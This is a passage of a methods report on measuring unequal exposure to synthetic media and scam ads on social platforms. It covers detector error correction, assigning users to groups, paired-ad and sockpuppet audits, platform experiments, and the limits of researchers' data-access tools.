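| Gemini-3.8-Flash, tested by Yu and colleagues | 60.0% | 1.6% | 1.27 |
| GPT-5-mini, tested by Chrysidis and colleagues | 55.0% | 15.1% | 1.03 |
| Average of ten visual detectors, tested by Yu and colleagues | 27.6% | 11.6% | 1.01 |

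False alarms cause nearly all of this error. A detector that caught only half of the synthetic items but never flagged a real one would measure 0.5 and 1 percent, and the ratio would still be 2. A researcher who needs only the ratio should choose a detector with few false alarms, or have people check every flagged item and discard the mistakes. The detector's misses then cancel out of the ratio if it misses the same share of synthetic items in each group.

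### Correcting the measured rate

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can also correct for them. The measured rate is the sum of the true detections and the false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first group, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which is 1 percent. For the second group, it is 2 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

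A weak detector makes the formula's denominator close to zero, which magnifies small errors. The denominator is only 0.16 for the average visual detector in the table. If the researcher's estimate of specificity were off by one percentage point, her estimate of the true rate would be off by about six percentage points, when the true rate is only 1 or 2 percent. With rare content, the formula can even return a negative rate.

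The worst failure occurs when the detector's error rates differ between groups. Suppose that 1 percent of what each group sees is synthetic. The detector catches 90 percent of synthetic content in both groups, but its specificity is 98 percent on the first group's content and 96 percent on the second's. The measured rates are then 2.88 and 4.86 percent, a ratio of 1.7. If the researcher corrects both rates with the first group's specificity, she gets 1 and 3.25 percent, which increases the ratio to 3.25 when it should be 1.

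Such a gap could easily arise. A model that reads captions will probably do worse in languages that were rare in its training data. One group may also see more images that people have compressed and reposted many times, or more content from a generator that the detector's developers never used.

In *Bias-Free*, Panda, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested several deepfake detectors and found no systematic difference in accuracy by the age, ethnicity or gender of the person in the image. But an exposure study needs a detector that is equally accurate across the groups of people who see the images. A detector could be equally accurate on young and old faces and still raise more false alarms in older people's feeds, because those feeds contain different material.

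Researchers can address this by measuring each group's error rates on a random sample of its impressions. Misses take much more work to measure than false alarms. With the 90 percent detector and a true rate of 1 percent, about one in 1,000 unflagged impressions is synthetic, so coders would have to examine tens of thousands to estimate how many the detector missed.

### Two attempts to count synthetic content

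In an early attempt to measure synthetic media on X, *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) searched the platform's crowd-written Community Notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for phrases such as "deepfake" and "synthetic image", and found 682 posts. After removing deleted posts and mistaken matches, they kept about 560, which together had more than 1.5 billion views. The share of noted posts with synthetic media rose almost fivefold in March 2023, after the release of a new version of the image generator Midjourney, and settled at about 0.2 percent that summer.

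That 0.2 percent is a share of posts with notes, not of everything on X, so it could fall if volunteers wrote more notes about other subjects. Corsi and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably found only a small subset of synthetic posts, and they deliberately excluded openly marked AI art. The three coders agreed closely on whether a post was political or contained a video, but they relied on the notes to decide whether it was synthetic, so their agreement does not confirm the synthetic label.

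Livernoche and colleagues used a detector instead of a crowd to label images. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the Canadian federal election, by searching for politicians' names and political hashtags. Their detector, trained on more than five million images, flagged 5.86 percent of the images as deepfakes. The rate was 7.9 percent on X, 3.3 percent on Reddit and 2.2 percent on Bluesky.

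Correcting for the detector's reported sensitivity of 77.9 percent and specificity of 99.2 percent brings the overall rate to about 6.6 percent. It also widens the gap between X and Bluesky from 3.6 times to about 5 times, although Livernoche and colleagues thought that the detector's errors were unlikely to affect their comparisons. The corrected figures are uncertain because the specificity estimate rests on only eight false alarms among 1,057 real images. Livernoche and colleagues also say that many of the non-political "deepfakes" were simple logo edits or overlays, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher.

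The finding that attracted most interest was about party politics. A language model read each author's five most recent posts and classified the author as left-leaning, right-leaning or unknown. The detector flagged 9.24 percent of right-leaning accounts' images and 3.87 percent of left-leaning accounts', a ratio of 2.4. (The abstract gives a narrower gap, 8.66 against 4.42 percent, but the counts by platform add up to the wider one.)

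Much of that gap arises because the two groups posted on different platforms. Most right-leaning posts were on X, where deepfakes were common, and more than half of left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where they were rare. On X alone, the deepfake rate was 9.70 percent for right-leaning posts and 6.45 percent for left-leaning posts, a ratio of 1.5. A real partisan difference therefore remains on X, but it is much smaller than the overall gap. On Bluesky the left-leaning rate was slightly higher, though right-leaning accounts posted only 53 deepfakes there.

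Neither study can show who saw the images. The Canadian data records the political leanings of the people who posted, and the view counts do not separate left-wing viewers from right-wing ones. Right-leaning accounts probably have mostly right-leaning followers, but opponents also share such images to mock them. Deepfakes also received far fewer views than their number suggests, making up 7.9 percent of the collected images on X but only 0.52 percent of the views.

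### Assigning people to groups

Errors in assigning people to groups also shrink the measured differences between groups. If one in five people assigned to each of two equally active groups belongs to the other, true rates of 0.3 and 0.1 percent are measured as 0.26 and 0.14 percent, and the ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.9.

The simplest way to assign people to groups is to ask them. Self-report lets people define their own identity and can cover traits that no company records. But the researcher also needs to know what each person saw, so participants usually have to share their feeds or platform data. Older people who refuse to install tracking software are probably less confident with technology than those who agree, and may be easier for scammers to deceive.

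Platforms hold the age and gender that users gave when they signed up, and these records cover almost everyone. But some users lie, often to pass a minimum age. Suppose that 5 percent of the imaginary platform's 4 million younger users had entered a birth year that made them over 65, but that their feeds looked like those of other young people. These 200,000 people would make up a sixth of the recorded older group and, because they use the platform more, over a third of its impressions. The measured share of scams in older people's feeds would fall from 0.3 to 0.225 percent, and the ratio from 3 to 2.25.

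Platforms also infer traits such as age and interests from users' behaviour, including the accounts they follow and the ads they click. These inferences are the right measure for some questions because the advertising system acts on them, but they can also be circular. If a platform classifies people as conservative partly because they watch AI-generated videos of conservative politicians, the "conservatives" in its data will by definition have seen more of those videos. The Canadian study has a milder version of this problem, since the five posts that determined an author's leaning could include the deepfake itself.

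In the United States, researchers who have people's names and addresses often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts for where the person lives. In an invented example, 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The person's district has 0.02 percent of the country's Black residents and 0.005 percent of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73 percent.

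The method works less well for Black Americans who live in mostly white areas and have surnames that are also common among white people. This can exaggerate or shrink a measured difference between groups. For example, the difference can look too large if scammers aim their ads at mostly Black districts, because the ads reach the people the method is most likely to classify as Black, and many of the Black people who don't see the ads are counted as white.

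When researchers know only people's locations, they can compare neighbourhoods. Suppose that people over 65 account for 40 percent of impressions in one town and 10 percent in another, and that the true scam rates are again 0.3 percent for them and 0.1 percent for younger people. Scams would make up 0.18 percent of impressions in the first town and 0.12 percent in the second, a ratio of only 1.5. A researcher could extrapolate linearly from the two towns to a place where everyone is over 65 and recover the 0.3 percent. This works only if each age group sees scams at the same rate in both towns. Advertisers who choose their audiences by location would break that assumption.

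### Race, religion and political opinion

Many of the best-known claims about targeting, such as those about Black Americans in 2016 and Muslims in India, concern race, religion or politics, which are the traits platforms are least likely to record. A company needs a user's age to enforce its minimum age and to sell advertising, but it has no similar reason to ask for her religion, and data protection law restricts what it may do with the answer. The EU's July 2026 regulation lets companies that provide or deploy AI systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but this does not help outside researchers.

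Public records can help researchers assign people to groups in a few places. Some American states record the party that voters register with, and a few, including Florida and North Carolina, also record race. Researchers can match these voter lists to other data by name and address. The lists omit people who have never registered, and people who have recently moved are harder to match.

Elsewhere, researchers usually have to infer the trait or ask about it. A name may suggest that someone in India is Muslim, but not whether she practises the religion, and some names are common to several communities. Asking is more accurate but produces small groups. A representative panel of 1,000 people will contain about 50 members of a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population, and two or three who see unusually many synthetic posts could determine the result.

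## Separate the algorithm's effect from senders' choices and users' habits

Even if every ad were labelled and every user's age known, the imaginary platform's log would show only that synthetic scams made up three times as large a share of older people's feeds. Scammers might have targeted older people, older people might click on more scams, or the platform's algorithm might have shown them more scams without anyone choosing that outcome. These causes call for different remedies. For example, banning advertisers from targeting by age would not reduce a skew caused by the platform's predictions.

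### Rival explanations

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) sorts the sources of unequal delivery into four groups: the audience an advertiser selects, the objective it sets, the platform's optimisation, and outside factors such as rival advertisers. The table divides these groups further and adds users' habits, which matter most for unpaid posts.

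| Explanation | How it could raise older people's exposure | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender targeting | The scammer limits the audience to over-65s or uploads a list of older people | Audience settings, including uploaded lists |
| Sender's objective and budget | The scammer asks for clicks instead of views, or bids too little to win the users other advertisers want | Objective, bids and daily budget |
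| Users' habits | Older users click on more scams, or follow accounts that share them | Clicks, follows and viewing time, by age |
| Who was online | The ad ran at hours when older people use the platform most | Active eligible users, by age and hour |
| Competition | Other advertisers pay more for younger people, so a cheap ad wins the older ones | All bids in each auction, including losing ones |
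| Prediction | The platform's model expects older people to respond | Predicted response for each user and ad, and tests that change the model |

Competition and prediction are especially hard to tell apart, because both work through the same auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula for ranking the ads that compete for a user:

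total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of the probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click for all adults, and the model predicts that older users will click 2 percent of the time and younger users 0.5 percent. Ignoring ad quality, the scam ad is worth 4 cents in an older user's auction and 1 cent in a younger user's. If the best rival ad is worth 2 cents in both auctions, only the older user sees the scam ad.

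Now suppose the model predicts a 1 percent click rate for everyone, so the scam ad is worth 2 cents in every auction, but rivals offer 3 cents for younger users and 1 cent for older ones. The scam again reaches only older users. An impression log would look identical in both cases, and researchers could tell them apart only by seeing the bids and predictions.

Users' habits are also hard to separate from the platform's predictions, because the model learns from past clicks. If older people do click on more scams, the model's prediction is accurate, and the algorithm responds to the habit by showing them more scams. Whether to blame the habit or the algorithm is partly a matter of definition. The useful measure for policy is how much exposure would change if the platform altered its model and users' habits stayed the same.

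Published source code is not enough to isolate the algorithm's effect. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that code alone rarely shows how a system made a decision, because decisions also depend on inputs and operating conditions, and that outsiders can't confirm that a platform runs the code it has published. Platforms' explanations to users can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

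### Delivery skew in numbers

Suppose a scammer sets an ad's audience to all adults in a country. In the week the ad runs, one million of them use the platform, and 25 percent of those users are over 65. The ad gets 400,000 impressions, and 50 percent go to over-65s. The delivery skew is over-65s' share of impressions divided by their share of eligible users, or 50 ÷ 25 = 2.

The exposure ratio for the same ad is 3, because the 250,000 older users saw it 0.8 times each on average and the 750,000 younger users saw it 0.27 times each. The exposure ratio differs from the skew because the skew compares older people with the whole eligible audience, which includes them, while the exposure ratio compares them with younger people.

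A skew of 2 can't come from the scammer's age settings, because the baseline includes only people those settings allowed. It also can't come from a surplus of older users that week, because the baseline leaves out anyone who didn't use the platform. It could still come from older users spending more time there. If over-65s received 50 percent of *all* ad impressions that week because they scroll for longer, the platform treated the scam like any other ad. If they received only 15 percent, the skew measured against all ad impressions was 3.3.

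The figure also doesn't measure intent. The scammer may have wanted older victims and expected an ad about pensions to find them, or may not have cared who paid. The platform's engineers may not have considered age at all, since a model that predicts clicks can learn from an ad's picture or wording. Evidence of intent would have to come from sources such as the scammer's messages, or internal documents showing that the company measured the skew and did not correct it. A sender who deliberately targeted a group can also produce a skew of 1. If the scammer had limited the audience to over-65s, that group would have made up 100 percent of both the eligible users and the impressions.

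### Paired advertisements

Outsiders cannot see the auctions, but they can buy ads. In a paired-advertisement audit, researchers run two ads at the same time, to the same people, and compare who sees each. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Build an audience whose make-up is known, for example by uploading names from public voter records.
2. Make two ads that differ only in the feature under test.
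3. Give both the same budget, objective and schedule, so that rival bids and changes in who is online affect them equally.
4. Collect the delivery statistics that the platform gives every advertiser.
5. Compare the group's share of the two audiences, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat with new audiences.

The researchers never learn the exact mix of people who were online. They don't need to, because it was the same for both ads.

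Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) developed this method on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending more than $8,500 on ads. Facebook reported viewers' age, gender and location but not their race, so the team uploaded lists of Black voters from some regions of North Carolina and white voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region of the impression. For some tests, they also targeted each ad at a second audience with the regions swapped, in case tastes differed by region.

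When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with identical targeting, men made up over 55 percent of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach. The ad's content had a much larger effect. An ad about bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75 percent male, and one about cosmetics to an audience over 90 percent female, though neither ad was targeted by gender. When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

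That suggested Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically instead of waiting to see who responded. To test this, Ali and colleagues made images 98 percent transparent, so people saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. For ads aimed at all American users, men made up about 60 percent of the audience when the invisible image was "masculine" and about 45 percent when it was "feminine".

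The effect also appeared in ads for real jobs. Given identical targeting, Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was up to 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi drivers to one that was 75 percent Black.

Facebook could have attributed these differences to qualifications, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired jobs that need the same skills at companies with different workforces. For example, 98 percent of Domino's delivery drivers were men, and more than half of Instacart's were women. They ran ads for three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn, testing each pair on three audiences. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the company with more women went to a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials gave a statistically significant result, and only barely. But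 the LinkedIn tests were less sensitive. In one set of trials, each ad drew between 454 and 907 impressions, and LinkedIn withheld the location of about a third or more of them, so the tests could have missed a modest skew.

The team also changed the objective, asking Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to apply. The gaps shrank but mostly remained significant. The advertiser's choice of objective therefore accounted for part of the skew, and the platform's own optimisation accounted for the rest.

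### The US settlement and later work

In 2022 Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations of discriminatory housing advertising and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Imana and colleagues describe the resulting Variance Reduction System. For each ad, it compares each group's share of the ad's impressions with that group's share of all ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences across groups. In the invented case above, if older people had received 25 percent of all ad impressions, the variance would be ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of the ad's impressions would have to move to remove the skew.

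When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7 percent must have a gender variance below 10 percent, and 81 percent must have a race variance below 10 percent.

To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. All 18 ads in the race comparison had variances above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. But across all 36 race and gender pairs, the system cut the average number of people reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 percent. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it barely worked. The audience for one hair product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black when the ad was undeclared, 55 to 60 percent when declared as a job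 or credit ad, and about 43 percent when declared as a housing ad.

The settlement's measure counts impressions, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass as perfectly balanced. Any exposure study that relies on impression counts has the same flaw. The measure also covers only race and gender, so Meta could fully comply while a housing ad went mostly to older people.

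*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a working campaign instead of test ads. An American state agency was advertising help for entrepreneurs on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks, men received 55 percent of impressions when the agency asked Google to maximise clicks and 48.6 percent when it asked for deeper engagement with the website. These figures count only users whose gender Google had inferred. Men clicked more often on the ads when the agency asked for clicks, which may explain the difference, though the researchers could not isolate the cause. They used the state's population, half male and half female, as their baseline. If more men than women searched for business advice, that would explain part of men's larger share in the first campaign.

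When the agency then split the clicks campaign to target men and women separately, men's share fell to 52.2 percent, but each impression cost more, and women were more expensive to reach than men.

This approach also excluded users whose gender Google had not inferred, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. A similar gap could be serious in an age study, because if many older people browse without logging in, any breakdown by age may miss their exposure to scam ads.

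### Pairing a synthetic and a real advertisement

The same method could test whether a platform delivers synthetic content differently. For example, a public library could advertise a free gardening talk on Facebook with two ads, one showing a photograph of a woman pruning roses and the other an AI-generated image of the same scene, with a woman of about the same age. Both ads would have the same wording, link, budget and objective. Meta reports delivery by age, so the researchers would not need to infer age from location.

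Two near-identical ads would bid against each other for the same people. Imana and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 tests by giving each version its own randomly drawn audience, and the library's researchers could do likewise. Suppose each version reached 2,000 people, and 30 percent of those who saw the synthetic ad were over 65, against 25 percent for the photograph. The standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

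Z = (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 3.5

Here 0.275 is the share of over-65s in the two audiences combined. A value above 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so 3.5 is strong evidence that the platform delivered the two ads differently.

A difference in delivery would not yet show that being synthetic was the reason. The generated roses might be brighter, or the woman's face larger, and Ali and colleagues' results with transparent images suggest that the classifier can react to details people would never notice. The researchers would need perhaps twenty scenes, plus some control pairs of two real photographs of the same scene to measure how much delivery varies between any two pictures. They should also record whether Meta adds an AI label, since a label could change who clicks. Running the test with both the clicks and reach objectives would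 help separate the effect of the advertiser's request from that of the platform's own choices.

Because the talk is real and free, the test would harm nobody. Its main limitation is that it doesn't use a real scam, whose promise of money might attract older people in a way that roses do not. Running real scam ads to find out would be unethical, so evidence about them has to come from the platform's records.

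### Accounts run by researchers

Researchers can't use paired ads to study unpaid posts, which have no audience setting or budget. They instead use sockpuppet accounts, whose recorded feeds can also show what research APIs leave out. In *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), the accounts imitated children in Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared that YouTube was teaching their children Russian. Research assistants labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. A simulated child who had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than a new user. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian.

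Scripted accounts usually behave in simple ways, and researchers often vary the accounts' behaviour along with the group they represent. When the accounts' feeds differ, researchers can't tell whether the platform responded to the stated age, for example, or to the behaviour. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by having a language model, GPT-4o, operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of American political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts on X.

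Within each persona, the researchers randomly divided the accounts into four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the others, they changed one signal: the birth date, the display name (to suggest a different gender) or the location of the internet connection. The model's instructions stayed the same, so a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old version of a persona would respond to a given post in the same way. The researchers could therefore attribute a difference between the groups' feeds to the changed signal.

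The 1,120 accounts browsed for 24 days from election day in November 2024, in eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each. Half the sessions used X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half its chronological "Following" feed. For each post, the model's output determined whether the account liked it, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. Across more than 200,000 exposures, toxic posts were 39 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and right-leaning posts were 23 percent more common. The frequency of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly between the feeds.

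The changed signals had little effect on average. An older birth date raised the extra share of toxic posts shown by the algorithm by 0.8 percentage points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the 18 comparisons made. Among 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and joint tests found effects on all six types of content measured. The same change of age, gender or place seems to have raised exposure for some kinds of user and lowered it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. With only 20 accounts in each group, the study was too small to identify reliably which personas were affected.

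Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may not act like the people it imitates, that new accounts may get different treatment from established ones, and that the weeks after a presidential election were unusual. Holding behaviour fixed also limits what the design can show about who is exposed. Suppose an algorithm ignores declared age but shows more scams to people who linger on them, and older people linger more. Sockpuppets that differ only in birth date would find no effect, even if real older people saw three times as many scams as younger people. The design measures the platform's response to a declared age, which is only one part of the difference in exposure.

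The study did not label synthetic content, which would be hard to do if such content is rare. If synthetic scams made up 0.1 percent of posts, each group of accounts would have seen about 25 of them in the algorithmic feed over the whole experiment, or fewer than two per persona.

### Repeating an audit

A single audit may not hold for long. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier sockpuppet studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). One study's code was incomplete and another's was unavailable. Some choices in the original studies also undermined the tests, such as having an account spend less time watching the videos it was supposed to like than watching the others.

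When the researchers ran a revised version in early 2025, more than three years after the first of those studies, the main finding had changed. The earlier work had concluded that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but now the strongest influence was how long an account watched a video. Feeds had also become more varied. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were on average 10 percent similar, measured by shared hashtags, compared with 35 percent in the earlier study. An auditor who compares one "old" account with one "young" account could easily mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of age.

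The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Feeds in different countries had almost nothing in common by a strict count of shared hashtags, but were around 65 percent similar under a looser measure that counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag.

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used data protection law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts. The viewing histories were almost exact, but the records lacked most accounts' likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through a web browser. If TikTok's algorithm never received those likes, an audit would wrongly conclude that likes have no influence. TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. An audit of age should therefore confirm that the platform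 recorded each account's age, run several identical accounts side by side, and repeat the test months later.

Official audits do not fill this gap. The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits every year. Solarova and colleagues examined first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors lacked methods for assessing how complex algorithms behave. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing staff.

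### Experiments run with the platform

The most direct way to measure an algorithm's effect is to change it for a random half of real users and leave the other half alone. The two halves are then similar, on average, in their ages, habits, friends and the advertisers who want to reach them. Usually only the platform can do this. The best-known examples are the studies academics carried out with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists papers on feed algorithms, reshared posts, political segregation and the effect of deactivating an account.

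Some of the studies described exposure across every active American adult on Facebook, which no sample of volunteers could do. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) found that the average user saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that exposure to those sources was highly concentrated.

The experiments then tested whether exposure changed people's views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language, but their scores on eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, did not detectably change. The 2026 study cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in users' feeds by about 70 percent on both platforms, again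 with no measurable effect on attitudes. We can infer little about fraud from these results, because a single scam ad can cost someone her savings.

The most disputed of the experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess led it, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary algorithm, and some readers took this as evidence that the algorithm was not to blame for misinformation.

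But the algorithm changed during the experiment. From about the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures designed to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and their co-authors calculated that the altered algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, according to University College Dublin, which Grabowicz had recently joined. The original paper did not report the changes, which Meta had reversed by March 2021.

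Suppose untrustworthy news made up 5 percent of the usual algorithmic feed and 4.5 percent of the chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed would slightly reduce exposure to it. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24 percent, to 3.8 percent, then in the same experiment the switch would increase exposure.

In their reply, Guess and his co-authors accepted that the results might have been different without the emergency measures, but they stood by the study. Random assignment still gave a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were during those weeks, so the experiment was valid. But it would be a mistake to apply its result to the algorithm that Facebook ran before the measures or after it withdrew them. Nobody tested whether the feeds would have changed people's attitudes under the usual algorithm, so the dispute does not show that they would have.

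A similar experiment could test the scam claim. Meta could randomly assign some users to a version of its ad auction that ignored predicted clicks. Suppose older people saw 0.6 synthetic scam ads a month and younger people 0.2 under normal delivery, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 in the altered version. The ratio of older to younger people's exposure would fall from 3 to 1.5. Click prediction would then account for a doubling of the ratio, and the remaining gap would come from advertisers' choices, competition and time online.

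In such a test, if scammers have fixed budgets, money they can't spend on users in the altered version may go towards reaching everyone else, which would exaggerate the algorithm's effect. Meta should remove any ad it already knows to be a scam, so researchers would have to label the ads afterwards, using a copy saved during the experiment. They would also need a dated list of every change to the delivery system during that time.

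## Check what the platforms' own research tools provide

Few researchers will run an experiment with Meta, and most begin with the tools that platforms offer to outsiders. These tools show what people posted and, for some ads, who saw them. Since 2023, companies have closed or begun charging for three of the most widely used tools.

### What closed in 2023 and 2024

From 2021, Twitter gave approved academics free access to its full archive of public posts, up to 10 million a month. They used it to study topics including elections, vaccine rumours and hate speech. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the company ended this access in 2023. Elon Musk had bought Twitter a few months earlier, and he renamed it X shortly afterwards. He said that scammers and opinion manipulators were abusing the free service to run bots. The fees that replaced free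 access were a barrier for many researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers welcome easier access to TikTok data ‘goldmine’*.

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its API. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments that academics had downloaded in bulk for years. AI developers were training models on Reddit's data, and Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the company should not give valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Researchers could still make small non-commercial requests, but they could no longer easily get Reddit's complete history.

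Meta's CrowdTangle let users search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and rank them by likes, comments and shares. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and election monitors used it to spot posts that were spreading fast. Meta closed it in August 2024, saying it gave an incomplete picture and that a new tool, the Meta Content Library, offered more.

The best-known evidence on the effects concerns Twitter. In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The Coalition campaigns for data access, so people whose work had suffered may have been more likely to respond. The count also doesn't measure how much wrongdoing went unnoticed as a result.

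Reporting based on CrowdTangle data once pushed Meta to disclose more. New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used the tool to publish a daily list of the Facebook link posts with the most engagement, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Meta objected that engagement is not the same as reach, and in 2021 it began publishing quarterly reports on the most viewed content. The objection was fair, but outsiders could not check it because CrowdTangle did not show how many people had seen those posts.

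The three tools returned posts, the accounts behind them, and total reactions or views, but did not record exposure by group. A researcher with all three could have counted synthetic scam posts and traced who shared them, but could not have determined whether anyone over 65 had seen one. The closures mainly harmed research on what people post and how it spreads. Meta's archive of ads in the EU, the public source that comes closest to showing exposure by age, opened in 2023, the year Twitter's free access ended.

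### Searching public posts today

EU law requires the largest platforms to give researchers public data, but the access they provide varies widely. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, scored 15 platforms in the EU, Britain and Brazil for its index *Data Not Found* (2026). It rated access to public posts "deficient" or worse on ten of them. YouTube and Bluesky scored highest.

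The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and updates in WhatsApp channels. On Facebook it includes Pages, groups, and personal profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers. Researchers can search it on a website or query it with code. The code runs only in a secure environment, where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Meta also lets approved researchers download some posts, but Meta's documents are inconsistent about which ones. They give the minimum for a personal profile as either 100 or 25,000 followers.

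Applicants must belong to an accredited university or to a non-profit whose main work includes public-interest research, according to Meta's *Get access*. They can apply from any country not under sanctions. In December 2025 Meta moved the review of applications from the University of Michigan to CASD, a French centre for secure data access. The review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's processing takes about another two to three. Meta's secure environment is free, but the University of Michigan's alternative has charged a fee since January 2026, according to the *FAQ* of SOMAR, the university's social media archive.

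Meta's *Data dictionary* lists the fields for each type of post. For a Facebook post they include the text, date, language, owner, reactions, shares and total views. No field divides the views by age, sex or country, or marks the post as AI-generated. On Instagram, a post counts as viewed after at least half of it has been on screen for only a quarter of a second.

In any seven days, the library allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 records, plus 500,000 comments. One query can return 100,000 results, so five broad searches could use up a week's records.

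Researchers can publish without Meta's approval, and Meta asks only for notice and attribution. But they need Meta's permission to combine the data with other data, for example to match scam posts to a bank's loss records. Meta also forbids them to use the data for "benchmarking purposes", and it can end their access at any time without giving a reason.

TikTok's research API is open to academics in the United States, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It is also open to non-profit researchers in the EU and to Brazilian institutions that study young people's safety online, according to TikTok's *Research Tools*. Applicants must show that their project has passed an ethics review, disclose its funding and explain why they need the data. TikTok usually replies within four weeks.

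Researchers at non-profits outside universities have to work in TikTok's own computing environment. In its test stage they get at most 5,000 records a day, and only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, so they would not see a scammer's new account.

The API returns a video's description, date, hashtags, likes, shares and total views, along with the country where its creator registered. TikTok's *Query Videos* also lists a field that Meta's library lacks, a tag for AI-generated content, which shows whether the creator or TikTok applied the label. TikTok added the tag in April 2025, according to its *Changelog*. The tag is useful, but Indicator's upload tests suggest that many synthetic videos won't have it.

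A query can return up to 100 matching videos in random order. Researchers could use this sample to estimate how many videos on a subject have the tag, but it would not be representative of what people watched.

TikTok's Research API allows 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day, and each query can cover at most 30 days. New videos take up to 48 hours to appear, according to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Queries for some older periods may return nothing. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* reports that requests for much of 2021 and early 2022 returned server errors and still counted against the daily limit.

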